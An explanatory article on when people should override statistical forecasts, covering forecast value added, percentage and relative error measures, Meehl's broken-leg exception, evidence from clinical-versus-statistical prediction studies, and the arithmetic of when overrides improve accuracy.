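# Judgmental overrides of statistical forecasts and the broken-leg exception

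## What a judgmental override is and how its effect is measured

A judgmental override is a person's replacement of a statistical model's forecast or recommendation with their own. Doctors, judges, lenders and production planners all work with such models, and they can usually disregard the output when a case looks unusual. Sometimes they are plainly right to do so. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a model predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the forecast should be overridden on learning that the person has broken a leg. Researchers call such a fact (rare, reliably known, missing from the model and nearly decisive) a broken-leg cue. People also claim exceptions when the model's forecast should have stood, and these are false exceptions. Whether overrides do more good than harm is an empirical question, and answering it requires carefully defining what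 counts as an override and how to score one.

A company's software forecasts that a product will sell 100 units in a month. This is the system forecast, the model's figure before anyone changes it. A planner expects a promotion and raises the figure to 130, which becomes the final forecast, the one used after people have reviewed it. The company then sells 120 units, so the system forecast missed by 20 and the final forecast by 10. The forecast value added is the error of the system forecast minus the error of the final forecast, here 10 units. It is positive when the change helped and negative when it hurt. The improvement came from private information, which is information about the case that the person has and the model does not.

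### Where the two forecasts come from

The model behind a system forecast is often very simple. A common choice is exponential smoothing, which blends the latest sales figure with the latest forecast:

next forecast = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × latest forecast

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. *Example: Method 11*, a page in the manual for Oracle's planning software, gives the usual range as 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose α is 0.3, last month's forecast was 97 and last month's sales were 107. The forecast was 10 units too low, so the software adds 30% of that error, or 3 units, to get a new forecast of 100. Each past forecast was also a blend of sales and the forecast before it, so earlier months still count, but with less weight the older they are. The latest month gets 30%, the one before gets 21%, and the one before that gets about 15%.

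The method is old and crude, but it is a serious benchmark for human forecasters. *Exponential smoothing*, a chapter in a 2023 textbook on demand forecasting, dates it to the 1950s at the latest and reports that it beat 92.5% of the entries in the M5 competition, a 2020 contest using Walmart sales data. Its weakness is that it uses only the product's own sales history, so it cannot account for next month's promotion or for the end of that promotion. After the month in which the company sold 120, the same rule gives 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 106, although the promotion that lifted sales is over. A planner who knows this has a reason to override the forecast again, this time downwards.

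*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes how this worked at a retailer and three manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household products. At the start of each period, the software produced its forecasts. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review them alongside promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock reports and customer information, and agreed the final forecast. The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of the system forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The pooled rate was 19%, but it does not represent any of the companies because the retailer supplied most of the forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters cited in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024),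 only a quarter of forecasts relied on statistical methods alone.

A recorded adjustment is weak evidence that the planner had relevant information. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, report that planners make changes in response to real news from sales and marketing, but also because of a large error in the previous forecast or a bias towards optimism.

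### Four acts that people call an override

A planner who changes 100 to 130 makes a judgmental adjustment, a change to the size of a numerical forecast. This is the easiest kind of override to score because both numbers estimate the same quantity. Adjustments also vary in size, so a company can apply only a fixed fraction of each one, a practice known as damping. If it applies half, the planner's 130 becomes 115.

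Replacing a recommended decision differs from replacing a forecast, because a forecast estimates what will happen, while a recommended order also depends on what shortages and leftovers cost. Fahimnia and colleagues separate the demand forecast from the demand plan, which adds restocking constraints, revenue projections and the service level, a target for how reliably stock should cover demand. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and recommends ordering 140, so that the shelves rarely run empty. A planner who orders 170 instead has changed the order without disputing the forecast. If sales turn out to be 120, it would be a mistake to score the 170 as a prediction, since such an order is meant to exceed expected sales.

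In practice people blur forecasts and stocking decisions. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which forecasters let service-level targets influence their forecasts, even though they were clearly told to give the most likely demand and their pay depended on accuracy. So some of what looks like bad forecasting in company data may be stocking decisions entered as forecasts, which forecast value added still counts as error.

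A veto blocks an automatic order without proposing another number. If a planner vetoes an order for 140 units, a default takes effect, such as the warehouse making do with the stock it has. The fair way to measure the veto's effect is to compare the default with the blocked order. A planner can be right that 140 units is too many and still do harm if the default is to order nothing.

Finally, a person can change the model's inputs. In the example, the planner could attribute 20 of the 120 units to the promotion, so that the software uses 100 in its smoothing and the next forecast stays at 100 instead of rising to 106. Judgment also affects the earlier choice of data, variables and logical procedures, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*. These interventions are hard to evaluate because the system forecast already includes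 them, so the company has no untouched forecast for comparison. If nobody edits the output afterwards, the forecast value added is zero, however much the intervention improved or worsened accuracy.

Changing a model's inputs and then adjusting its output also risks double counting. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, notes that correcting for a cue the model already includes has this effect. For example, a planner who enters a promotion as an input and then raises the forecast to account for it counts the promotion twice.

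### Scoring many adjustments at once

Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, point out that one forecast error is not enough to tell bad luck from a bad method, so companies need a run of records. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, says they need at least the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for every item and period. A hundred items over 52 weeks make 5,200 such records. In Gilliland's sample report, a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, has an average error of 50%. The statistical model reduces the error to 40%, and management's changes raise it to 42%. The value added is therefore 10 percentage points for the model and minus 2 for management's changes. Gilliland warns that differences this small may be due to chance.

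His report is in percentages for a reason. An average miss of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30, and if an analyst averages raw units across a catalogue, the big sellers swamp the rest. The usual remedy is to divide each error by actual sales:

absolute percentage error = 100 × |actual − forecast| / actual

For the promoted product, the absolute percentage error is 16.7% for the system forecast and 8.3% for the final one. Over many forecasts, the mean of these errors is called the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and the median is called the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE).

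Dividing by actual sales makes the percentage error larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low by the same number of units. If the forecast is 100 units and the company sells 120, the error is 16.7%. If it sells 80, the error is 25%, because the same 20-unit miss is divided by a smaller number. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) observed in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* that the error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no upper limit.

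Forecasters can therefore get a better MAPE by forecasting low. Kolassa and colleagues illustrate this with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 4 gives 81%, and forecasting 2, which is much too low on average, gives 52%.

Measuring error as a percentage of actual sales biases studies of overrides against upward adjustments. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 130 in two separate months. In the first month, sales are 130, so the override removes an error of 30 units. In the second, sales are 100, so it creates an error of 30 units. The two effects cancel out in units, but in percentages the gain is 30/130, or 23 points, and the loss is 30/100, or 30 points, so the overrides appear harmful overall. If the planner instead cuts the forecast from 100 to 70 twice, and sales are 70 and then 100, the gain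 is 30/70, or 43 points, and the loss is 30 points. These overrides appear to show skill, even though their effects also cancel out in units.

The choice between mean and median can matter even more. In the following invented example, a planner raises five forecasts from 100 to 130, each because of a planned promotion. Four of the promotions go ahead and the fifth is cancelled.

| Actual sales | Error of system forecast (100) | Error of final forecast (130) | Forecast value added, in units |
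|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 10 |
| 125 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 20 |
| 130 | 23.1% | 0.0% | 30 |
| 140 | 28.6% | 7.1% | 30 |
| 25 | 300.0% | 420.0% | −30 |
| **Mean** | **77.7%** | **87.9%** | **12** |
| **Median** | **23.1%** | **7.1%** | **20** |

The planner's overrides look harmful when measured by the mean percentage error but very good when measured by the median. The mean is largely determined by one product with tiny sales. The median has the opposite defect because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the planner had raised the fifth forecast to 1,000, the median would still be 7.1%.

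Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found this conflict in 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Planners had adjusted 69% of the forecasts. Adjustment made these forecasts less accurate by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which rose from 34.5% to 37.2% even after the most extreme 2% of values were dropped, but more accurate by the median (MdAPE), which fell from 25% to 20%. Davydenko and Fildes also confirmed that percentage errors are biased against upward adjustments. For most products, raising the forecast improved accuracy most in months of high sales, where a large divisor shrinks the gain, and reduced accuracy in months of low sales, where a small divisor inflates the loss.

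Their own measure avoids dividing by sales. For each product they compute the mean absolute error (the average miss in units, ignoring its sign) of the final forecasts and divide it by that of the system forecasts. A ratio of 0.5 means that the planners halved the error. They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, giving more weight to products with more forecasts:

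average relative error = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

Here r is a product's ratio, n its number of adjusted forecasts and m the number of products. The measure uses a geometric mean because an ordinary average would mislead. If the planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which would suggest that the adjustments did harm, but their geometric mean is 1, which means no change. On the company's data the measure was 0.90, so the adjustments cut the error by about 10%. Even the upward adjustments, which had raised the trimmed MAPE from 31% to 41%, showed a 4% improvement on this measure.

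Of these results, the 10% figure is the one to believe for this company, but the measure has limits. It treats a miss of 20 units as twice as bad as a miss of 10, and a surplus as just as bad as a shortage of the same size. Davydenko and Fildes also recommend it for products that sell only occasionally, which is more doubtful. Kolassa and colleagues show that for such products the forecast with the lowest absolute error is often a flat zero, which is useless for planning, and a ratio of absolute errors seems to have the same problem. This hardly affects the 10% figure, since only 4% of the company's records had zero demand.

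### Outcomes that nobody sees

Few fields suit the study of overrides as well as demand planning, because company files hold both forecasts and the eventual sales. If a planner raises the software's forecast from 100 units to 130, the files keep both figures with their dates. Some weeks later the company also has the sales figure, whichever forecast it used, so an analyst can work out how wrong the rejected forecast would have been. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in this way. Sales are an imperfect measure of demand, however, because a company that stocked only 100 units cannot sell 120 even if customers want them.

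A criminal court can observe whether a judge's override of a risk model was mistaken only when the judge releases the defendant. Suppose the model recommends release before trial, but the judge orders detention for fear that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Detention prevents both, so no one can learn whether the fear was justified. If the judge instead releases someone the model rated as high risk, the court can see whether that person flees or commits another crime.

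A natural way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released is to look at released defendants of the same age, with similar charges and criminal histories. That comparison is fair unless the judge ordered detention because of something the file omits, such as a threat in the courtroom. But studies of judges' overrides are largely trying to find out whether judges have such private information, so using this method requires assuming an answer to the question being studied. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn away, as does anyone who vetoes an action and later wants to know what effect it would have had.

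## Meehl's broken-leg example and what makes it a safe exception

Some private information is strong enough to act on without a study. Meehl introduced the broken leg in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and returned to it in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* In his example, a sociologist has an equation for predicting who will go to the cinema on a given night. Based on facts such as age and occupation, it gives a 0.90 probability that a certain professor will go. Then his doctor reports that the professor has broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the 0.90 and put the chance near zero.

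The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Suppose one professor in a thousand has a leg in plaster on any given Friday. A sample of 500 professors would more likely than not contain no such case, and a single case would be too few to estimate an effect. The sociologist can't list every such event in advance either, since the professor might also have flu or be under arrest. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, add that rarity is no reason to ignore these facts, because together they may affect a sizeable group of people.

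Common knowledge can fill the gap because everyone knows how a broken leg affects walking, climbing stairs and taking buses, and an evening at the cinema usually involves some of each. Someone who has never thought about injured film-goers can still estimate that the probability of going is near zero, and almost everyone else would choose about the same number.

### Four features, and some harder cases

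Meehl's 1957 article picks out four features that make the exception safe:

- The broken leg is an objective fact, which anyone who doubts it can check.
- Its correlation with staying put is nearly perfect.
- There are no interactions: the leg keeps the professor at home whatever his age, occupation or taste in films.
- The prediction needs no doubtful theory, only what any layperson knows about legs.

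Meehl contrasts the broken leg with the case of a patient called Jones, whose clinician wants to set aside a formula's prediction because of a psychological interpretation. Suppose the clinician thinks Jones resents his therapist and will soon break off treatment. A colleague can't check resentment as they could a fracture, and inferring it from a remark in a session depends on a theory that other clinicians may reject. Resentment is also only loosely correlated with leaving, and its effect likely interacts with other factors, perhaps the patient's family or the therapist. Grove and Meehl think psychotherapists, parole boards and admissions committees are normally in this position, seldom knowing either the supposed fact or its link to the outcome with much accuracy.

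The broken-leg exception is safe in a familiar setting largely because observers already know what a cast means and how a broken leg affects going to the cinema. A traveller in an unfamiliar culture could observe a hard white casing around a man's leg just as objectively, but wouldn't know that it means a fracture. It could be ceremonial dress for an event at the cinema. Even if the leg is broken, local custom might oblige the neighbours to carry the man to public entertainments. The traveller therefore can't assume a near-perfect correlation between the casing and staying away from the cinema, or rule out interactions, and any prediction from the casing depends on a shaky theory of local customs.

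A planned sales promotion falls between the cases of the professor and Jones. It is a fairly objective fact because it is on the marketing calendar, although companies do cancel promotions. It will probably raise sales, but a planner who changes a forecast from 100 units to 130 also has to estimate the size of the increase. That depends on the price cut, the season and what competitors do, with many interactions among them, so the planner needs at least a rough theory of how customers respond. Promotions also recur, so a company that has run forty of them can estimate their usual effect and put it in the model, which the sociologist can't do for a broken leg.

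A pandemic is an objective fact too, and if the government closes the cinemas, predicting attendance needs no doubtful theory. Most other forecasts are harder. Demand for flour or the rate of loan defaults may change a great deal, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on income, fear and government policy, and differ between groups. A pandemic also changes every case at once, a problem that none of the four features captures.

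### Keeping score of the clinician

A clinician who overrules the formula for Jones claims to have found a subclass of patients to which the formula's figure doesn't apply. Such a claim is legitimate in principle, because even if 75% of patients with Jones's test scores do well, a small group among them may do badly. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An actuary would start with the rate for white men aged 75, raise it for his damaged heart valve and lower it for his daily five-mile walk. Each figure is a correct frequency for some class of people. A narrower class describes the individual better, but it must contain enough people to give a stable rate.

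Old files usually can't confirm or refute the clinician's claim because they contain too few patients like the one in question. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups. A clinic with 5,000 records would average about five patients per group. The clinician's reason for singling out Jones may also be something Jones said that morning, which appears in nobody else's file.

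So if the clinician puts Jones's chance of doing well at 30%, that number is a non-frequency probability, a measure of how strongly the evidence about this one patient seems to support the prediction rather than a frequency anyone has counted. Rejecting all such probabilities would be a mistake, because the near-zero chance for the professor is one of them. But a clinician can feel just as sure about a bad inference as about a good one.

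Meehl's solution was to record how often the clinician's exceptions turn out to be right. The exceptions may have nothing else in common, but the same person claimed them all, so they form a class with a success rate. In a passage from his 1954 book, quoted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Meehl grants that a clinician may notice something unusual that statistical techniques miss. But once this leads to a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". Suppose the clinician overrules a yes-or-no formula 100 times and is right 40 times. The formula would have been right the other 60 times, so the clinic would do better to ignore these overrides. Meehl would have the clinic check the clinician's confidence in the same way, by looking up how often he was right in the past when he said he was surer than usual.

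A clinic without such a record still has to decide what to do about Jones today. Meehl's advice was to overrule the formula if the situation is as clear as a broken leg and otherwise "very, very seldom". The philosophers Bishop and Trout quote this advice with approval in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*.

### The record behind Meehl's caution

The evidence in 1954 was fairly thin. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. But Meehl warned that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were, and that researchers had tested some of the formulas on the same cases they had used to fit them. Nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from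 psychosis or success in training. By 1957 his count had reached 27.

Grove and Meehl's review covers 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons between human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour. They included a study only if both methods predicted the same cases and the clinicians had at least as much information as the formula. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The 8 had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience and professional training made little difference. Recht cites a later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues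 (2006) of 48 predictions, in which the statistical method did better in 52%, the two methods performed similarly in 38%, and the clinicians did better in 10%.

This is strong evidence for using a formula as the starting point. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, because these studies mostly compare a clinician's overall accuracy with the formula's. Grove and Meehl first try to infer the accuracy of the exceptions from these overall results by simple arithmetic. Where clinician and formula agree, they are equally accurate. If the clinician were usually right in the remaining cases, where he overrules the formula because of a supposed broken leg, he would be more accurate overall. Since the studies show that he isn't, his exceptions must usually be wrong.

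The argument works only if every disagreement is a claimed exception, but Grove and Meehl say that most may not be. Clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. In an invented example, a clinician and a yes-or-no formula make predictions for 1,000 patients and disagree about 200.

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
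|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician claims an exception | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Clinician weighs the same facts differently | 180 | 70 | 110 |
| **Total** | **200** | **85** | **115** |

The clinician gets 30 fewer cases right than the formula, although three quarters of the claimed exceptions were right. If the clinic forbids exceptions but leaves everything else to the clinician, the difference grows to 40. If it uses the formula for everyone except the 20 patients claimed as exceptions, it gets 10 more cases right than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl call this a very important research question and say they know of no study that addresses it. Experiments in which people saw the rule and could depart from it come closer to addressing it, and in most of them people did worse than the rule.

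The psychologist Robyn Dawes, one of Meehl's co-authors, informally tested claimed exceptions at the University of Oregon. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a simple statistical rule could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the graduate admissions committee considered and later rejected, without excluding anyone it accepted. The following year, Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen. He secretly added any who had failed it but had a particular strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, another applicant had better scores and a comparable strength.

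The test shows how easy it is to treat a striking fact about a person with a poor score as a reason to make an exception without checking how many people with good scores share it. The test did not measure how these applicants would have done as students.

### Two defences of human judgment

The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued in 1990 that people should keep using their own judgment, in combination with models, to make predictions. Some medical evidence supports him. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which a critical-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. The doctor had examined the patients, taken their histories and reviewed their X-rays and laboratory results, and this extra information may well explain the better predictions.

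Dawes and colleagues reply that people should use their judgment to improve the model. If doctors notice something useful, researchers can record it as a variable, even if it is only a subjective rating, and estimate its weight from the data. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine dimensions and for overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had noticed useful information but combined it badly. In intensive care, a later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, predicted whether patients would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

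This answer works well for knowledge that applies to many patients, but it doesn't help much with the broken leg, because nobody can estimate a weight for something that happens once. A forecaster with a better model would still need a policy on rare exceptions, and Meehl's "very, very seldom" may be as good as any other.

Bishop and Trout are more permissive about overriding some rules than others. They call a rule grounded if people have a theoretical explanation for its success. Their example is a rule for judging the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a PSA blood test, a biopsy score and an MRI scan. Doctors understand well why each of these except age helps. An ungrounded rule works without anyone really knowing why. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, predicts violent reoffending from twelve facts, including alcohol abuse and separation from a parent before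 age sixteen. It has proved reliable in several populations, but no well-confirmed theory explains why most of these facts help.

Bishop and Trout argue that experts can sometimes improve on a grounded rule, especially if a reliable theory directs them to a cue that the rule omits. They want people to resist making exceptions to ungrounded rules, even when an exception seems reasonable, because people invent causal stories too easily. For example, psychiatrists once blamed autism on rejection by the mother, partly because parents of autistic children could recall times when they had not been accepting of the child. Even with grounded rules, Bishop and Trout caution that an expert may apply a good theory badly and that a new rule can probably incorporate whatever the expert knows.

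The distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite explain the broken leg. Even if the sociologist's equation were entirely ungrounded, it would still be right to overrule it. Bishop and Trout give an even clearer case, a colleague's rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend. The colleague admitted that one should correct the rule whenever it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending. People can see that without knowing why the rule works. The most important consideration is how well they understand the link between the new fact and the outcome.

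Understanding why a rule works does help in less obvious cases. A doctor who knows why PSA predicts cancer also knows that an infection can raise it, and so can recognise a patient whose score is misleading. Someone who doesn't know why a rule works can't use this kind of knowledge to spot exceptions, and may also fail to notice that the rule already accounts for the fact that seems exceptional.

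### Whether scoring by averages rigs the contest

Recht's objection is to the contest itself. He argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, statistical rules win almost by definition. To see why, take everyone with the same recorded data and suppose that a fraction q of them go to the cinema. The forecaster must give them all the same probability p. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between p and the outcome, which is 1 for going and 0 for staying at home. The average penalty is then

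q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is smallest when p equals q. If 90% of the group go, a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a penalty of 0.10, and a forecast of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.13. So if the future resembles the past, nobody working from the same data can reliably beat a well-estimated frequency. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

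The mathematics is right, but it applies to forecasters who have the same data, and a clinician who knows about the broken leg has more. The leg puts the professor in a different group, where q is close to zero, and the same formula then favours a forecast close to zero. Grove and Meehl's results are evidence about how people use information and don't follow from a definition. In most of their studies, the clinicians had all the data the statistical formula had and more, so they could in principle have outperformed it, but they rarely did.

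Recht is more persuasive about what averages leave out. Doctors and judges consider benefits that no accuracy score includes, and patients care more about their own outcomes than about the average. Grove and Meehl answer the point about patients well. They imagine a dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five. The prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will never play again. But this example doesn't address the other benefits. A judge who releases a defendant because a sick child depends on him may fully accept the model's estimate of the risk, just as a planner can change an order without disputing the forecast.

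### A single exception and a change of regime

A broken leg is a single exception. The sociologist learns nothing from it about other professors, and the equation will apply to this one again when he recovers. Bishop and Trout stress returning to the rule afterwards, since even a justified departure can weaken the habit of using it. A pandemic that closes the cinemas is a change of regime, meaning that it changes the relation between the predictors and the outcome for everyone. Changing the model is then better than overriding 500 forecasts one at a time, because the sociologist would be repeating the same correction and could apply it inconsistently.

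Critics of statistical prediction often claim that models are too rigid to cope when the world changes. Dawes and colleagues reply that a model can learn systematically from its errors, while clinicians often never find out how their predictions turned out. One method they describe is to add a variable D, which is 0 before the change and 1 after it:

prediction = a + b·x + c·D + d·x·D

Here x is an ordinary predictor, such as the number of free evenings a person has each month. Before the change, each free evening adds b cinema visits to the prediction. After it, each adds b + d, and c raises or lowers everyone's prediction. If b was 0.5 and people now make 0.2 visits per free evening, d is −0.3.

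This method's weakness is that it needs data from after the change to estimate c and d, and in the first weeks there are hardly any. Recht points out that if outcomes are completely unlike past experience, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. Dawes and colleagues let an analyst use judgment by starting with a belief about when and how the equation has changed and revising it as outcomes arrive. But that judgment applies to the whole set of predictions, so it doesn't justify a clinician deciding each case separately.

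Slow changes are easier to miss. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Meehl's scorekeeping could also help detect these changes. If clinicians overrule a formula for half their patients, nearly always in the same direction, and usually turn out to be right, the most likely explanation is that the formula is out of date. Bishop and Trout think that keeping a rule current will often matter more than working out when to depart from it.

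Bishop and Trout take a similar view of moving a rule to a new population. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide on violent offenders in India. It might well be less accurate there than in Canada, where researchers developed it. But the alternative is unaided human judgment, which would be just as untested in India and has done worse than the rule elsewhere. For an important decision, they would first test both on the new cases. If there were no time, they would use the rule.

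## The arithmetic of when an override pays

Meehl's advice to overrule a formula "very, very seldom" follows from arithmetic if real exceptions are rare. Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In 10 of the cases, something like a broken leg makes the rule wrong, and in the other 990 it is right 80% of the time. The rule alone gets 792 predictions right, or 79.2%. A reviewer then looks at every case and reverses the prediction whenever the case seems exceptional. Even if she spots 9 of the 10 real exceptions and wrongly flags only 5% of the ordinary cases, her overrides reduce accuracy to about 77.1%.

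The 9 real exceptions are pure gain. But 5% of 990 is 49.5 ordinary cases. The rule would have been right in 39.6 of them and wrong in 9.9, so reversing them all costs 29.7 correct predictions on balance. In general, overriding raises accuracy only if

b × h > (1 − b) × f × (2p − 1)

Here b is the share of cases that are real exceptions, h is the share of those exceptions the reviewer catches, f is the share of ordinary cases she wrongly flags, and p is the rule's accuracy in ordinary cases. The last factor is 2p − 1 because reversing an ordinary prediction loses a correct answer with probability p and gains one with probability 1 − p.

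In the example, the reviewer breaks even when f is about 1.5%, or 15 of the 990 ordinary cases. Catching the tenth exception would add only one correct prediction, against a loss of 29.7. She would do better to act only on the clearest cases. If that meant catching 5 of the 10 exceptions but wrongly flagging only 0.5% of ordinary cases, she would gain 5 correct predictions and lose about 3.

The table gives the break-even value of f for a reviewer who catches 90% of exceptions.

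| Share of cases that are exceptions | Rule 60% right in ordinary cases | Rule 80% right | Rule 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 23.7% | 7.9% | 5.3% |

A clinic seldom knows b or f, but it can track how often its overrides are right, as Meehl proposed. The reviewer is right in 18.9 of her 58.5 overrides, or 32%, but she would have to be right in more than half to improve accuracy. About half of her correct overrides are luck.

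Some parole data show how hard that standard can be to meet. Recht describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared his scoring method with two psychiatrists' predictions for 1,000 men who came before the Illinois Parole Board. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate parole, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. They weren't overriding a rule, but if the board had started by predicting that nobody would violate parole, the first psychiatrist's warnings would have made its predictions less accurate, and the second's would have made almost no difference.

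The condition assumes that the reviewer's mistakes fall at random among the ordinary cases, but they may not. If she tends to flag cases where the rule is less reliable, and it is right in only 60% of them, her 49.5 mistakes lead to a net loss of 9.9 correct predictions instead of 29.7, and she nearly breaks even. If she is drawn to striking cases that the rule handles well, the loss is larger.

### How many exceptions there can be

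The subclass that a clinician claims as an exception can only be so large. Suppose a formula is right for 75% of patients and the clinician claims to know a group for whom it is right only 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients the formula fails 250. If failures make up 60% of the group, the group can't contain more than 250/0.6 patients, or about 417. For a formula with this success rate, the limit is

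largest share of cases = 0.25 / (1 − r)

where r is the formula's success rate within the claimed group. At r = 0.4 the share is about 42%, and at r = 0, where every member is a true broken leg, it is 25%.

Even these figures are too high, because they hold only if the formula is right for every patient outside the group. If it is right for 85% of the others, a group with r = 0.4 can make up only 22% of patients.

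The limit can be used to check people who override often. Reversing predictions improves accuracy on average only in cases where the formula is right less than half the time. If a formula is right 75% of the time, a clinician who reverses more than half of its predictions must therefore be wrong in most of those cases. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to a fifth. Neither limit holds if the formula is out of date.

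### The twice-the-gap rule

That limit doesn't apply to demand planners, because nearly every numerical forecast misses by some amount. For the product with a system forecast of 100 units and sales of 120, any final forecast between 100 and 140 reduces the error. A final forecast of 140 misses by the same 20 units as the system forecast, and a higher one misses by more. An adjustment therefore reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between the system forecast and the outcome.

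Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, turn this into a ratio:

β = (final forecast − system forecast) / (actual sales − system forecast)

The final forecast's error, divided by the system forecast's error, is |1 − β|. A planner who raises the forecast to 130 has a β of 30/20, or 1.5, and halves the error. One who cuts it to 95 has a β of −0.25 and increases the error by a quarter. The adjustment helps if β lies between 0 and 2. If the system forecast was exactly right, β is undefined and any change increases the error.

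Planners often miss that target. Petropoulos and colleagues applied the ratio to more than 18,000 adjustments of monthly forecasts for 774 pharmaceutical products at a multinational company. Only 49% of the adjustments reduced the error. In 25.4% of cases the planner more than doubled it (β below −1 or above 3). An adjustment can remove no more than the original error but can add any amount, so a planner can help more often than not and still make the forecasts less accurate overall.

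Nobody knows β in advance. Before raising a forecast from 100 to 130, a planner can ask whether sales are likely to end up above 115, and therefore closer to 130 than to 100.

### Events that may or may not happen

Planners often know how large a change would be but not whether or when it will happen. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014) studied a large industrial company whose salespeople forecast each customer's orders, then worked through several such cases in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, scoring forecasts by absolute error.

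Say a customer has a 40% chance of ordering 30 extra units. If the salesperson leaves the forecast alone, the expected miss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 units. Adding the full 30 raises it to 0.6 × 30 = 18, and adding 15 raises it to 15. If the event has probability *p*, adding *a* units changes the expected miss by *a* × (1 − 2*p*), as long as *a* is no larger than the possible extra order. An increase therefore reduces the expected miss only if the event is more likely than not.

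Knowing that an order is sure to come can be useless for reducing forecast error if the month is unknown. Suppose an order for 60 extra units will arrive in one of the next three months, each equally likely. Ignoring it produces a total error of 60 units. Adding 20 units to each month's forecast produces an error of 40 in the month the order arrives and 20 in each of the other two, for a total of 80. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen conclude that the salesperson needs to know the month before an adjustment can reduce the error. They add that the information may still be valuable for planning, which is a good reason not to judge salespeople by monthly accuracy alone.

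Uncertain timing matters less when the change is permanent. If a customer will start buying 30 more units a month, and the increase is equally likely to begin in any of the next six months, the chance that it has begun first exceeds one half in the fourth month. Raising the forecast by 30 units from then on cuts the expected total miss over the six months from 105 units to 45.

Pooling customers also lowers the break-even probability. If two customers each have a 40% chance of ordering 30 extra units, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Adding 30 units to their joint forecast reduces the expected miss from 24 units to 15.6. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen put the break-even probability for two customers at about 0.3 instead of 0.5, provided the two decisions are independent. If both customers are waiting for the same government contract, the break-even probability is 0.5 again.

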